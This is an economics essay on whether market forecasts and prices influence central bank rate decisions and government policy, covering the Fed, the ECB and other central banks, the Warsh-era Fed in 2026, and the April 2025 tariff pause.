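A forecast's influence is hard to measure from outside because prices and decisions share most of their causes, above all economic data and the plans that officials hint at. Anticipation and influence would therefore leave the same record of prices and decisions, which economists call an identification problem.

In a simple version, let *q* be the chance of a rate rise if the committee ignored markets, *p* the market-implied chance, and λ the weight the committee gives to the market. The chance of a rise is then

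*q* + λ(*p* − *q*).

If traders judge the economy and the committee correctly, *p* equals *q* and the second term disappears, so the record looks the same whether λ is zero or large. Influence can be detected only when the price is wrong about the committee's own inclination. If *q* is 40 percent and an accident pushes *p* to 60 percent, the chance of a rise stays at 40 percent when λ is 0 and goes to 50 percent when λ is one half.

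### What a clean case would need

A convincing case of influence would start with a price move that neither economic data nor officials had caused. For example, a bank might buy a huge amount of insurance against a rate rise, or a false news report might circulate for a few days. The case would also require the committee to follow the move with a decision that could not have been predicted from its members' stated views. Otherwise, the members may have been heading for that decision anyway.

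Both conditions are hard to meet. In *Policy, News and Noise*, a preliminary paper, Karagedikli and Kuttner (2025) split movements in the expected federal funds rate into parts caused by unexpected decisions, data releases and official communication. They find that major data releases and speeches by the Fed chair, the two causes a clean case has to exclude, strongly influence expectations. They also find that decisions have rarely surprised markets in recent years, except during periods of drastic cuts, so there are few surprises to study.

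Members' stated views are also a poor record of what they would have done. FOMC members stop commenting more than a week before a meeting, and data that arrive after that can change their minds without outsiders knowing. Their earlier speeches may also have been attempts to move the market.

### Price moves that no announcement explains

Officials talk off the record as well as in speeches, so a price move without a data release or a speech may not be an accident. In *Informal Central Bank Communication*, Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) uses the timing of share returns to argue that a good deal of news about Fed policy reaches markets through off-the-record talk.

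From 1994 to 2011, US shares gained about 0.5 percent on average in the 24 hours before a scheduled FOMC announcement, when officials may not speak publicly. From 1994 to 2016, daily returns were 0.12 percentage points higher in even-numbered weeks, counted from each meeting, than in odd-numbered ones. Before 1994, the Fed often changed rates between meetings, mostly in even weeks, which suggests that its internal debates follow the same two-week cycle. Governors' calendars from 2007 to 2018 also support this, since returns were 0.15 points higher on even-week days when a governor spoke with a Reserve Bank president than on other even-week days. Allowing for speeches and published minutes hardly changes these results.

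One objection to the leak explanation is that the returns are positive on average, so leaked news would have to have been good for shares year after year. Vissing-Jorgensen answers that the Fed was repeatedly more generous than investors expected, and futures-implied rates did tend to fall in even weeks. Her answer is possible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody observed the conversations, and she doesn't test whether the resulting prices changed any decision.

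Vissing-Jorgensen's evidence is more useful as a warning about what counts as an accident. In June 1999 the manager of the Fed's portfolio told the committee that anyone who had traded bonds since the May meeting using only its announcement, the data and the chair's testimony "would have lost a lot of money". A subscriber to expensive newsletters would have done a good bit better. Vissing-Jorgensen tried to buy one and found that it cost $120,000 a year. A price can therefore reflect confidential information that appears in no public archive, and someone who copies the price will seem to understand the committee remarkably well.

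Officials may also leak a plan to see how markets react. According to a newspaper account she cites, Bernanke seems to have used a newsletter in August 2011 to float Operation Twist, in which the Fed later exchanged short-term bonds for long-term ones. If a bad reaction would have stopped the plan, the market influenced the decision, but an observer would have seen only a rumour that proved correct.

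The transcripts show that leaks worried FOMC meeting participants. Vissing-Jorgensen found 114 FOMC documents from 1948 to 2013 that discuss leaks. In December 2011, after press reports about the agenda, Bernanke told colleagues that it complicated their work if the public expected "delivery of certain outcomes at certain dates".

### Anonymous leaks at the European Central Bank

The closest thing to a statistical test comes from the euro area. In *The Economics of Public Policy Leaks*, Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023) studied 368 anonymous disclosures about monetary policy that Reuters, Bloomberg and Market News International reported between 2002 and 2021, each timed to the minute. They measured how far interest-rate swaps moved from five minutes before each report to thirty minutes after it. The moves were about 60 to 95 percent larger than normal, and 15 to 30 percent larger than those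 after public statements by members of the Governing Council.

The moves after leaks are small in absolute terms. The slides for *Central Bank Communication by ???* (Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder, 2023) give a normal move in the two-year rate of 0.43 basis points and an average move after a leak of 0.79. Even leaks about policy rates moved it by only about 1 basis point.

Ehrmann and colleagues then asked whether a leak moved rates closer to where they stood after the next meeting. Suppose the one-year rate is 3.00 percent before a leak, 3.02 after it and 3.05 after the meeting. The leak reduces the distance from 5 basis points to 3, a change of −2. If leaks revealed the coming decision, or if the council felt bound by the expectations the leaks created, the average change should be negative. For leaks, it was close to zero and not statistically significant at any maturity. For public statements,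 it was slightly but statistically significantly negative for rates of up to two years, between −0.04 and −0.05 basis points.

The researchers conclude that most leaks come from members with minority opinions, and that leaks do not bind the council. The first conclusion fits their other findings that leaks tend to push rates against the recent trend, that leaks are more common when policymakers disagree, and that attributed statements by council members tend to reverse the leaks' effects. According to a leak in January 2023, which the slides use as an example, support was growing for a smaller rise of 25 basis points in March, but the ECB raised rates by 50.

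The claim about lock-in is weaker than it sounds because the test has little power. Suppose a leak moves the two-year rate by 0.8 basis points and other news typically moves it by another 5 before the meeting ends. If the leak had no lasting effect on the rate, the average score would be about +0.05. If its full effect lasted beyond the meeting, the score would be about −0.05. The standard error of the two-year estimate is about 0.10, so the study could not reliably distinguish these two cases. It does count against the idea that a single anonymous report routinely locks the council in, since that would require much larger market moves than those observed.

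In the same slides, each additional leak before a meeting is associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point higher chance that the council changes policy. The proposed change probably causes the leaks, rather than the leaks influencing the council, because insiders have more to leak when a change is under discussion.

*The Not So Quiet Period*, by Rieder and Gnan, used confidential data on ECB policymakers who spoke during the quiet period before meetings between 2008 and 2021. Market reactions to these breaches were up to twice as large as the median reaction to an ordinary speech. The breaches were linked to how far inflation in a policymaker's own constituency was from the ECB's target.

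### June 2022: a press report in the quiet period

On 4 May 2022, Jerome Powell said that a 75-basis-point rise was "not something the committee is actively considering". He expected half-point rises in June and July if the economy developed as forecast. The next day, ForexLive (2022) reported that FedWatch gave an 82.9 percent chance of a 75-basis-point rise in June, and asked whether technical factors were distorting the figure. They probably were, because the Federal Reserve's minutes describe a broad consensus on half-point rises in June and July that lasted until the inflation report of Friday 10 June. A researcher who relied on the 82.9 percent figure would wrongly conclude that traders had expected 75 basis points for six weeks before the Fed yielded to them.

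The inflation report showed annual inflation of 8.6 percent, though economists had expected it to slow. Investors began to bet on a larger rise in interest rates, but on Monday morning its chance was still only about 25 percent, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service. That afternoon the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were likely to consider 75 basis points. The chance rose to about 57 percent within minutes, and CoinDesk (2022) reported a chance of 94 percent on Tuesday, up from 35 percent a day earlier. On Wednesday the committee raised the interest rate by 75 basis points, though Esther George voted for 50.

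Most of the change in the odds therefore came after the article rather than after the data, and Fed officials had made no public comment since 4 June, as Schneider reported for Reuters. This would be an excellent natural experiment if the article had been independent of the Fed, but Goldman Sachs's chief economist guessed that it was a hint from the Fed's leadership. The article cited no sources for this, so the hint is an inference, though a widely shared one.

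If the guess is right, the price went to 94 percent because the leadership had more or less decided. The economic case was also strong on its own. In *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Powell, 2022), the chair pointed to May inflation, which had come in above expectations.

The best argument for influence comes from Vincent Reinhart, a former secretary of the FOMC who was by then chief economist at an asset manager. *That Was the Week That Was* (Reinhart, 2022) compares the Fed's decision in June 2022 with the one in November 2021. In November, the committee had prepared markets for a particular pace of reducing its bond purchases, and unwelcome inflation figures arrived shortly before the meeting. Powell later said that he had considered going faster but had kept to what the Fed had already "socialized". In June 2022 the Fed could likewise have raised the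 rate by 50 basis points and warned of 75 in July. Reinhart believes it instead arranged for markets to expect 75 first.

On his account, expectations did limit the committee until its officials changed them. If the market-implied chance of a 75-basis-point move had still been 25 percent on Wednesday morning, some members might have settled for 50. But officials already wanted 75 and moved the price to make it possible, so the price was not what pushed the committee towards it.

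Reinhart also reports that the yield on four-week Treasury bills moved by an average of 1.74 basis points on scheduled FOMC announcement days under Powell, and by 1.78 on all days. He takes this as evidence that Powell never wanted to surprise markets on those days. The figures would look much the same if traders were simply good at predicting the Fed. At his press conference, Powell did not answer a question about his part in changing expectations that Monday. The full transcript of the meeting, due around the start of 2028, may show whether members discussed it.

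### September 2024 and December 2025

In September 2024 the Fed was about to make its first cut in four years, and only the size was in doubt. After a slightly high reading for core consumer prices on 11 September, the market-implied chance of a half-point cut fell to around 15 percent. Over the next few days, articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* described the choice as a close one, and by the 16th the odds were about even. In *The market is listening to the media*, Kawa credited the shift to journalists who cover the Fed, above all Nick Timiraos, who had also written the June 2022 article. On the 18th the committee cut by half a point, with one member voting for a quarter-point cut.

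One argument for anticipation rests on the weak jobs report published just after the July meeting. Powell said in September that the committee might well have cut in July if it had seen those figures, so a double-sized cut was a natural way to catch up. On this view, the reporters knew the committee well, and traders learned from them.

The starting price matters more than the final one for judging influence. When the market-implied chance of a half-point cut was 15 percent, such a cut would have been a severe shock, and a committee that dislikes shocks had a reason to avoid it. At 50 percent that reason disappears. If the articles affected the decision, they probably did so by removing an obstacle to the larger cut. Market expectations would then have made a difference without forcing the committee to cut by half a point.

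The December 2025 case began on 21 November, when John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in a speech that he still saw room to lower rates "in the near term". The market-implied chance of a December cut rose from about 40 percent to about 70 percent that day. On 10 December the committee voted nine to three to cut rates by a quarter point. Two dissenters wanted no change and the third wanted a half-point cut.

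A government shutdown had delayed or cancelled the October and November reports on jobs and consumer prices, so the committee met without them. New data are therefore a less likely explanation than in June 2022. That doesn't make the price move independent of the committee's thinking, because Williams is its vice chair and always has a vote. Traders had good reason to think he was describing his own intentions and perhaps Powell's, and the simplest reading is that he was.

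Vissing-Jorgensen's view that expectations bind a committee more when they rest on its own formal statements gives some support to the other reading. A speech by the vice chair should therefore bind colleagues more than an unsourced article. Still, the rate would have stayed where it was only if five of the nine members who voted for the quarter-point cut had preferred no change. If the speech decided the outcome, it must have persuaded all five to vote for the cut instead.

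### Decisions that defied the price

Central banks have also gone against clear expectations. The four examples below differ in how precisely anyone could state the odds. Rate contracts existed for the British and Australian decisions, but the evidence of expectations came mainly from surveys for the Fed's bond purchases and from the currency market for the Swiss franc.

| Decision | What markets or economists expected | What the bank did | Market reaction |
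|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 18 September 2013 | A first reduction in bond purchases of $85 billion a month | Left purchases unchanged | Ten-year yield fell about 0.15 points; US shares reached a record |
| Swiss National Bank, 15 January 2015 | No change to the minimum price of 1.20 francs per euro | Abolished the minimum | Euro fell to around 1 franc; Swiss shares lost almost 9 percent |
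| Bank of England, 4 November 2021 | Markets leaned clearly towards a rise from 0.10 to 0.25 percent; economists were divided | Held, by seven votes to two | Two-year yield fell about 0.2 points; sterling lost over 1 percent |
| Reserve Bank of Australia, 8 July 2025 | A cut from 3.85 to 3.60 percent, at odds above 90 percent | Held, by six votes to three | Australian dollar rose by just under 1 percent |

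Investors' forecast that the Fed would buy fewer bonds influenced its 2013 decision, in the sense used here, by making a reduction less likely. Bernanke told reporters that the committee could not let market expectations dictate its actions, but the committee's statement gave the recent tightening of financial conditions as a risk to the economy. Ten-year yields had risen from under 2 percent in May to nearly 3 percent in early September, largely because investors expected the reduction. By acting on their forecast, investors had helped create a reason for the committee not to fulfil it. Had they expected no reduction, yields would have been lower and the case for reducing purchases stronger.

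The Swiss National Bank had promised since 2011 to buy as many euros as necessary to keep the franc from becoming too strong. Three days before it stopped, its vice chairman said publicly that the policy must remain a cornerstone. The bank explained that the euro's fall against the dollar had made the minimum exchange rate unsustainable, and its chairman, Thomas Jordan, added that it could leave such a policy only by surprise. If traders had put the chance of an exit at 80 percent, they would have bought huge amounts of francs, forcing the bank to buy that many more euros or give up at once. The bank therefore depended on the mistaken forecast of no change, because a high published probability of an exit would have made an early one more likely.

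The Bank of England's decisions in late 2021 are better evidence of a committee willing to disappoint traders. In October its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that the Bank would "have to act" on inflation, and many investors took this as a promise to raise the rate in November. The committee left the rate unchanged because it wanted to see what happened to employment after the government's pandemic wage subsidies had ended in September. It projected that inflation would be slightly below target after three years if Bank Rate followed the path markets expected, which suggests it thought traders expected too many rises. Six weeks later, in December, it surprised people again by raising the rate when the Omicron variant had led most economists to expect no change.

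In Australia the governor, Michele Bullock, said the disagreement was about timing, not direction. The board wanted to wait for the full quarterly inflation figures, and it cut the rate in August. A forecasting question about a cut in July therefore resolved against odds of more than nine to one, while a question about a cut by the end of August resolved as traders had expected. Whether the traders' forecast counted as correct depended on how the question-writer worded the deadline.

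These decisions show that central banks don't always deliver what markets have priced in. Expectations could still have a weaker influence. If they had raised the chance of an Australian cut from 80 to 90 percent, the board would still have held one time in ten. And if markets are well calibrated, a cut priced at 95 percent should fail to happen one time in twenty, even if the board never looks at prices.

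### How many meetings a real test would take

None of the seven decisions meets both conditions for a clean case. Officials caused, or probably caused, the late price moves in June 2022 and December 2025, and the reporters whose articles moved the odds in September 2024 may have had official guidance. All seven decisions are also famous, so the split of three with the market and four against it is not evidence either way. To get a fair sample, a researcher would take every meeting for which the odds moved by, say, 20 percentage points without a data release or a known hint, and record what the committee did.

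Even that would take a very long time. Suppose that accidents raise the market-implied chance of action by 20 percentage points and that half of this passes through to the decision, making the committee 10 points more likely to act. To detect this difference by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 390 meetings with such a push and 390 without. At eight meetings a year, the FOMC would take almost a century to hold them. Pooling many central banks would shorten the wait, but only if they all respond to markets in roughly the same way, which the British and American cases give some reason to doubt.

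Researchers could learn more from each meeting by searching transcripts for members who changed position after a price moved. They would also have to include meetings like the one in November 2021, at which Powell considered reducing bond purchases faster and decided against it. The Fed did what traders expected, prices hardly moved, and nobody outside the Fed would have known there had been a choice if he hadn't mentioned it six weeks later.

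## The Federal Reserve in 2026: a test with less guidance

Kevin Warsh became Fed chair in late May 2026, and the committee dropped forward guidance at his first meeting, in June. Researchers might now see market prices that officials have not steered. If prices and decisions used to agree mainly because officials told traders what was coming, surprises should now be larger. If prices and decisions still agree, either traders can read the economy and the committee without help, or the committee is following market prices.

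The experiment is only partial, because much of the guidance survived and the Fed was also dealing with an energy shock and a divided committee.

### What Warsh changed

The June statement was shorter than previous statements and contained no hint about future rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Warsh also declined to say what would persuade him to raise rates. He submitted no projections of his own, and the committee discussed a single proposal instead of the usual range of alternatives.

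His reasoning resembles Morris and Shin's reflection problem. He called market prices "probably the most important source of information to guide central bankers", and said the Fed deprives itself of that information when prices merely reflect what it has said. He wanted traders to react to economic data without first asking how the Fed would respond.

A chair with this view may not mind surprising markets, but he still intends to learn from them. If Warsh concluded from rising bond yields that the economy was stronger than he had thought, and voted to raise rates for that reason, traders' expectations would have influenced his vote. With less guidance, those expectations could therefore influence the Fed less through its reluctance to surprise markets and more through what it learns from them.

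Warsh's colleagues kept publishing their projections for the policy rate, known as dots. In June nine of them projected a rise by the end of the year, and a reporter told Warsh that markets had taken this as forward guidance. Warsh replied that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers. The median dot was 3.8 percent, as an even split between one rise and no change would produce.

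The new statement also promised that the committee "will deliver price stability", and investors evidently still studied the Fed's words for clues. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026) report that bond prices soon implied lower near-term inflation, and that investors told the New York Fed the committee's apparent resolve was part of the reason.

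More changes may follow. Warsh appointed a task force on communications, which he hoped would finish by the end of the year, and in July he asked colleagues about holding six scheduled meetings a year instead of eight. The committee made no decision, and the 2026 calendar stayed the same. Anyone writing questions about later years should check the meeting dates and expect more news between meetings if the gaps become longer.

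### The decisions so far

Before Warsh arrived, traders expected little change in interest rates that year. Options prices implied around a 30 percent chance of a rate rise by the first quarter of 2027, according to the April minutes of the Federal Reserve (2026). The median respondent to the New York Fed's survey still expected two quarter-point cuts over the following year. The committee left its target range at 3.50 to 3.75 percent in April, as it had in January and March.

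The table covers the meetings under Warsh. The last column gives the gap, in basis points, between the change prices implied and the change the committee made.

| Meeting | Expectation beforehand | Decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 June | About 99% for no change | No change | 0.25 |
| 28–29 July | About one in three for a rise | No change, by nine votes to three | 8 |
| 15–16 September | About 90% for a rise | Rise to 3.75–4.00% | 2.5 |
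| 27–28 October | No change widely expected | No change, by ten votes to two | Small |
| 8–9 December | Rise fully priced in by 3 December | Pending | – |

The June decision surprised almost nobody, but expected rates then rose quickly. By late July, yields on US government bonds were 25 to 30 basis points higher. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh said some of the increases in market rates were around the top tenth for periods between meetings in the last two decades. He said market participants "are learning to play the ball, not the referee", and attributed the increases to their attention to economic data and perhaps to the reduction in guidance.

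Fed staff gave the committee a somewhat different explanation. According to the July minutes, they attributed the rise in yields partly to FOMC communications that investors found more restrictive than expected, at a time when the economic outlook had changed little. On this account, traders were still reacting to the Fed, so the price moves of June and July were not the chance movements needed for a clean test of whether market expectations influence policy.

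In July, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan voted for a quarter-point rise. The majority, including Waller, preferred to wait. Participants generally thought that the data due before September could clarify the inflation outlook. Various participants also noted that financial conditions had tightened, partly because markets expected the committee to make policy more restrictive "before long".

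Many participants said a rate rise would probably be necessary if inflation did not decline, and it did not. Fed staff had estimated core inflation at 3.3 percent for June, and their estimate for August was 3.4 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026). Unemployment had fallen to 4.1 percent and hiring had picked up. A trader could have predicted the September rise from the July minutes and these figures, without assuming that the committee cared what traders thought.

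Even so, about half of the fund managers in one survey expected no rise before November, although futures prices implied about a 90 percent chance of one in September. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Waller* that on 3 September Waller made a case for leaving rates unchanged, because a coming revision to the official inflation measure might show that price pressures were easing. Fed staff later estimated that the revision would lower August core inflation from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. Traders still gave a rise high odds when the committee met.

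The Fed published new interest-rate projections, known as "dots", with the September rise. EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026) reports that twelve participants projected one more quarter-point rise in 2026, four projected rises totalling half a point, and two projected no further change. Warsh said the committee had removed "a dose of accommodation", which EY took as a sign of more tightening because officials had previously called policy "modestly restrictive".

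Sixteen of the eighteen participants who submitted dots expected at least one more rise, with only two meetings left. Traders had strong official guidance about the year-end rate but very little about whether the rise would come in October or December. The odds of an October rise fell when Warsh gave no sign of wanting one. Ruberry (2026) reported on 7 October, in *US Fed minutes show bank is unlikely to hike rates in October*, that markets had priced in a December rise instead.

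The committee held rates in October, and many participants wanted more information before raising them again. They cited the durability of AI investment, financing conditions, geopolitics and the effects of the September rise, according to RTTNews' *Fed Minutes Confirm Most Officials Expect Further Rate Hikes* (2026). A few called the decision close. Others who supported holding said the rises that markets had priced in for December and 2027 were "broadly consistent" with their own views and made waiting less risky. NDTV Profit reported that a few officials who wanted a rise could have accepted no change if market participants had clearly understood that more tightening was likely.

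Officials on both sides of the October decision thus treated an expected later rise as a partial substitute for an immediate one. This is the best evidence from 2026 that market expectations influence the Fed, and here they made an October rise less likely. If traders had expected no rise in December or 2027, some officials who found the decision close might have supported raising rates in October. But the minutes do not show how many of these officials had a vote.

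### How investors interpret silence

A chair who says nothing can still move prices, because investors draw conclusions from his silence. Officials have sometimes corrected prices they thought were wrong, as they probably did in June 2022. Investors who expect such corrections will take silence to mean that officials agree with current prices.

Suppose that the market-implied chance of a rise is 85 percent. Investors believe that a committee planning to hold would warn them 80 percent of the time, and that a committee planning to raise would say nothing. If no warning comes, they should raise their estimate to

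0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.2) = 97 percent.

But if the chair never gives warnings, his silence contains no information and the estimate should stay at 85 percent. Investors who misjudge his habits will be too confident, which will make it harder for a committee that dislikes surprises to hold rates steady.

Silence can also lower the odds of a rise, as it did before the October meeting. Suppose investors see a 35 percent chance of a rise and believe that a committee planning one would prepare them for it 60 percent of the time. If they hear nothing, their estimate falls to 18 percent. In both examples, silence makes the more likely outcome look even more likely, because only the less likely one would need a warning. Warsh wants prices to reflect the economy, but they will partly reflect guesses about his silence until investors learn what it means.

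Other officials also fill the gap. Mint's *Fed officials are chatting up a storm* reports that Bank of America economists counted more public appearances by Fed officials in two weeks of November than in any comparable period since the beginning of 2025. A chair could once have indicated which side was gaining ground. Warsh's reluctance to do so may be encouraging his colleagues to argue more forcefully, which would intensify the competition to influence market expectations that Vissing-Jorgensen described. The count fits that explanation, but officials might have spoken often before such a contested meeting even under a more talkative chair.

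### Waller's case for delivering expected rises

In a speech in London on 10 November, Waller made the year's most explicit argument for acting on market expectations. He began by noting that officials had indicated before and during the October meeting that more rate rises were likely, and that traders had priced them in. Market rates had therefore gone up, so some of the tightening had taken place before any vote.

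For this reason, Waller thought the committee did not have to act at consecutive meetings and could hold rates in October. According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Christopher J. Waller favors 25 bps rate hike in December* (2026), he said that after clear and credible communication, "what really matters is that those hikes are eventually carried out".

But the Fed could not wait indefinitely, because market rates would "immediately fall" if the rises never came. According to The Standard's *Fed's Waller plans to support at least a quarter-point rate hike*, Waller would support a quarter-point rise in December even if the October inflation figures, due later that day, showed an improvement.

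The arithmetic of a two-year loan supports his distinction between delaying a rise and abandoning it. Delaying a quarter-point rise from 28 October to 9 December lowers the average overnight rate over the two years by 25 × 42 / 730, or about 1.4 basis points. Cancelling the December rise lowers it by almost 24 more.

If Waller's account of his reasons is accurate, market expectations affected when he wanted to raise rates more than how high he wanted them to be. If traders had expected no more rises, he would have had no expectations to satisfy in December, but he would also have had much less reason to hold in October and might have voted for a rise then. Traders' expectations could therefore change the answer to a question about a single meeting, but might not change the answer to one about the rate at the end of the year.

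His argument also covers only rises that officials had "promised", not every move that markets expect. The committee had therefore largely created the expectations that he wanted it to meet. If a rumour had produced the same prices, yields would still have fallen after a hold, but the Fed would not have broken a promise.

### A half-point rise instead of guidance

In the same speech, Waller said the committee should consider raising rates by half a point in December if core consumer prices had risen 0.3 percent or more in October. Economists expected a rise of 0.2 percent. That morning, traders saw almost no chance of a half-point increase, according to Sky News Arabia's *والر*.

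By 18 November he had gone further, telling CNBC, "You have to go 50 in December," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Daly Emphasizes Need For Rate Hikes, But With A 'Measured Approach'*. Market pricing implied only about a 10 percent chance of a half-point rise.

The two positions are consistent because Waller wanted tighter financial conditions and was not trying to avoid surprises. He wanted the Fed to confirm traders' expectations when they expected enough tightening, but was willing to shock them when he thought they expected too little. A model in which every policymaker prefers the outcome markets consider likely would predict that he supported a December rise, but not the size he preferred.

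His case for a half-point rise rested partly on Warsh's approach. According to WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026), he argued that without more communication, markets would not know whether a quarter-point rise in December would be followed by another in January. If investors saw a 50% chance of a second rise, a quarter-point rise in December would lead them to expect 37.5 basis points of tightening by the end of January, whereas a half-point rise would deliver 50 immediately. A chair who refuses to make promises may therefore give colleagues a reason to favour larger moves.

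The argument is weaker than it looks because futures already implied quarter-point rises in both December and January when Waller spoke. His colleagues were also unconvinced. John Williams had said the day before that an unusually large move was unnecessary, and Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, wanted a "measured" pace. Traders seem to have given Waller's view no more weight than any other voter's.

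The outcome of the December meeting is not yet known. Prices on 3 December implied an average rise of 26.6 basis points, so a quarter-point rise would be a surprise of less than 2 basis points. A half-point rise would be a surprise of about 23 basis points, nearly three times the July gap, and strong evidence that the committee is willing to act against market expectations.

### Other explanations for the surprises

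The gaps for June, July and September average almost 4 basis points, compared with about 1 in the record that Diercks and colleagues examined. Without July, the average is 1.4. Record demand for insurance against a rate rise may have exaggerated the July odds, so July's gap may overstate how surprised traders were. One meeting is not enough to show that the Fed has become harder to predict.

The committee chose the outcome markets favoured in all three of those months, but this is not much evidence that it follows markets either. Even if the committee ignored market prices, the chance that it would choose the favoured outcome all three times would be 0.99 × 0.67 × 0.90, or about 60 percent, assuming the prices were well calibrated.

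An energy shock is a good explanation for changes in expectations between meetings. The conflict in the Middle East escalated before the July meeting and pushed up oil prices, and tensions rose again before September. Traders could not have known this in April. But they can see the oil price on the morning of a decision, so the shock explains less of the gap that remains then. It also does not fully explain why the expected policy rate rose more in the United States than in other advanced economies between June and July, although the relatively strong US economy may account for the difference.

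The division on the committee is a more serious alternative, because it can cause surprises on the day of a decision. When a vote is close, traders can understand the economy perfectly and still misjudge the result. The division also began before Warsh became chair. Continuum Economics' *FOMC keeps rates on hold but three of four dissents are hawkish* (2026) reported four dissents in April, three of them by members who favoured tighter policy.

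Comparing the Fed with other central banks could help separate these explanations. The European Central Bank faced the same energy shock and also raised its policy rate before the September meeting, but it had no new chair who rejected guidance. If surprises grew at the Fed but not at the ECB, the energy shock would be an unlikely cause, though divisions within the Fed could still be one.

Options prices are another check, because they show how much traders expect interest rates to move. At the June press conference, a reporter asked Warsh whether less guidance would make markets more volatile. According to the Federal Reserve's July minutes, market-implied interest-rate volatility was largely unchanged since the June meeting. By September it had increased somewhat for longer-term rates, but energy prices had also jumped in the meantime.

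## Tariffs, budgets and other decisions made under market expectations

Presidents and finance ministers also watch markets, so a forecaster can ask the same questions about them as about a central bank: which forecast reaches them, how it could change the decision, and in which direction. Market expectations often move governments in the opposite direction from central banks. A central bank committee that dislikes surprises leans towards what traders expect, but a government may drop a policy because investors expect it to last and sell shares and bonds.

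### One week in April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on dozens of countries. Krugman's *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* estimates that the announced rates would have raised the average US tax on imports from about 2.5 percent to about 20 percent. By early afternoon on 9 April, US shares had fallen 11 percent and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen by about half a percentage point, according to Axios' *The "Trump put" wasn't dead, it was just resting* (2025). Bond prices fall when yields rise, and a rise of that size lowers the price of a new ten-year bond by about 4 percent. Investors usually buy these bonds when shares fall, which made the sell-off more alarming.

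That morning Trump had urged people on social media to "be cool". Hours later he paused most of the tariff increases for 90 days. GBH (2025) reported that most countries still faced a 10 percent tariff and China faced 125 percent.

Trump's explanations for the tariff pause conflict. On the day of the pause, he said people "were getting yippy" and afraid, and GBH reported that he told journalists market moves, especially in bonds, had factored into his decision. According to White House pool reports published by The American Presidency Project (2025), he also said it wasn't just the bond market. About two weeks later he told *Time* magazine, "No, it wasn't for that reason", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says Market Rout Didn’t Influence 90-Day Tariff Pause* (2025). In the same interview, according to Fox Business' *Trump 'wasn't worried' about the bond market tsunami*, he said the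 bond market had the "yips" but he did not.

The first explanation deserves more weight. Trump gave it within hours, and he later had a reason to take it back, because a president who admits that falling bond prices change his mind gives his trading partners a reason to hold out. *Inside Trump's tariff retreat*, a CNN account by Liptak, Zeleny and colleagues, also attributes the pause to fear of a catastrophe in the bond market. Economists quoted in PolitiFact's *What is the bond market and why is it so important* suspected that bonds had mattered more than shares, but they were inferring this from outside the administration.

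If bond and share prices did cause the tariff pause, traders helped prevent the outcome they expected. Prices fell so far because many investors thought the tariffs would stay. If they had been sure on 3 April that Trump would back down within a week, they would have sold less, and he would have had less reason to back down. The Fed's decision in September 2013 to keep buying bonds at the same pace had a similar cause, since yields had risen when investors expected it to slow its purchases.

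Markets had also jumped a few days earlier on a false report of a pause. A correspondent in CNN's *Trump Authorizes 90-Day Pause On Some Tariffs* (2025) called this an unintended "test run". Neither economic data nor officials had caused the jump, so it resembles a natural experiment, but it was too brief to test whether higher prices would have made a pause less likely. It may still have mattered by showing the White House how much relief a pause would bring.

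The pause brought only partial relief. The ten-year yield was back at 4.48 percent by 11 April, according to Fortune's *Trump didn't care that the stock market was crashing* (2025), and the remaining 10 percent tariff was still several times the average rate before April. A forecasting question on whether Trump would "withdraw" the tariffs could have resolved either way, depending on how its writer treated a partial and temporary pause.

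### When traders expect a retreat

In Trump's first term, investors relied on the "Trump put", the idea that he would change a policy if markets reacted badly. (A put is an option that protects its owner against a fall in price.) Axios noted that the put had seemed to be gone in the second term until the tariff pause in April 2025. It may have worked then because traders had stopped counting on it.

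After the pause, traders had more reason to expect further retreats. Schwartz (2026) explains in *The TACO moments that have defined Trump’s second term so far* that "Trump Always Chickens Out", or TACO, became a common refrain whenever he backed off a threat. If traders act on this belief, prices fall less after each new threat and the pressure to retreat weakens, so a confident forecast of a retreat can make one less likely.

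Suppose a new tariff would lower share prices by 20 percent if traders were certain it would stay, and not at all if they were certain the president would retreat. If they put the chance of a retreat at *p*, shares fall by 20(1 − *p*) percent. Suppose also that the president's chance of retreating rises in proportion to the fall, from zero if shares hold steady to 100 percent if they fall by 20 percent. The actual chance of a retreat is then 1 − *p*.

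| Chance of retreat that traders expect | Fall in share prices | Actual chance of retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 70% | 6% | 30% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

Only a forecast of 50 percent is correct once traders have acted on it. Anyone who concluded from a few retreats that the chance was 90 percent would be badly wrong once everyone else had concluded the same. If a court ruling or a trade deal would end the tariff 30 percent of the time whatever markets did, the actual chance becomes 0.3 + 0.7(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast, and the correct forecast rises to about 59 percent. The forecast affects the outcome less if the president responds less to markets, and not at all if he ignores them.

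The record since then doesn't show how often market pressure produces a retreat. A list of reversals such as Schwartz's leaves out the threats Trump carried out. The average US tariff has fallen to about 7 percent by Krugman's estimate, but this is also a poor measure of such retreats, because he attributes the fall to legal setbacks, exemptions and importers' workarounds. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the largest round of tariffs. Trump then turned to other trade laws, and by October he was charging duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on imports from 60 economies, according to AP's *Trump sticks with tariffs even as US voters turn against them* (2026).

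In late November 2026 he announced plans for another round of tariffs, although they were unpopular and his party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections. *Liberation Day Round 2.0?* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Washington was preparing tariffs on 16 economies and that the investment funds most exposed to them had "barely flinched".

The self-defeating account predicts such calm, but it has other possible explanations. Traders may have expected the new tariffs to be small or to replace existing ones, and the government had not yet published the details. As with the share price of a troubled firm that may get help, a prediction market on the decision itself could help distinguish between the explanations. If traders in that market expected the government to withdraw the tariffs, the calm would be a reason to doubt that it would.

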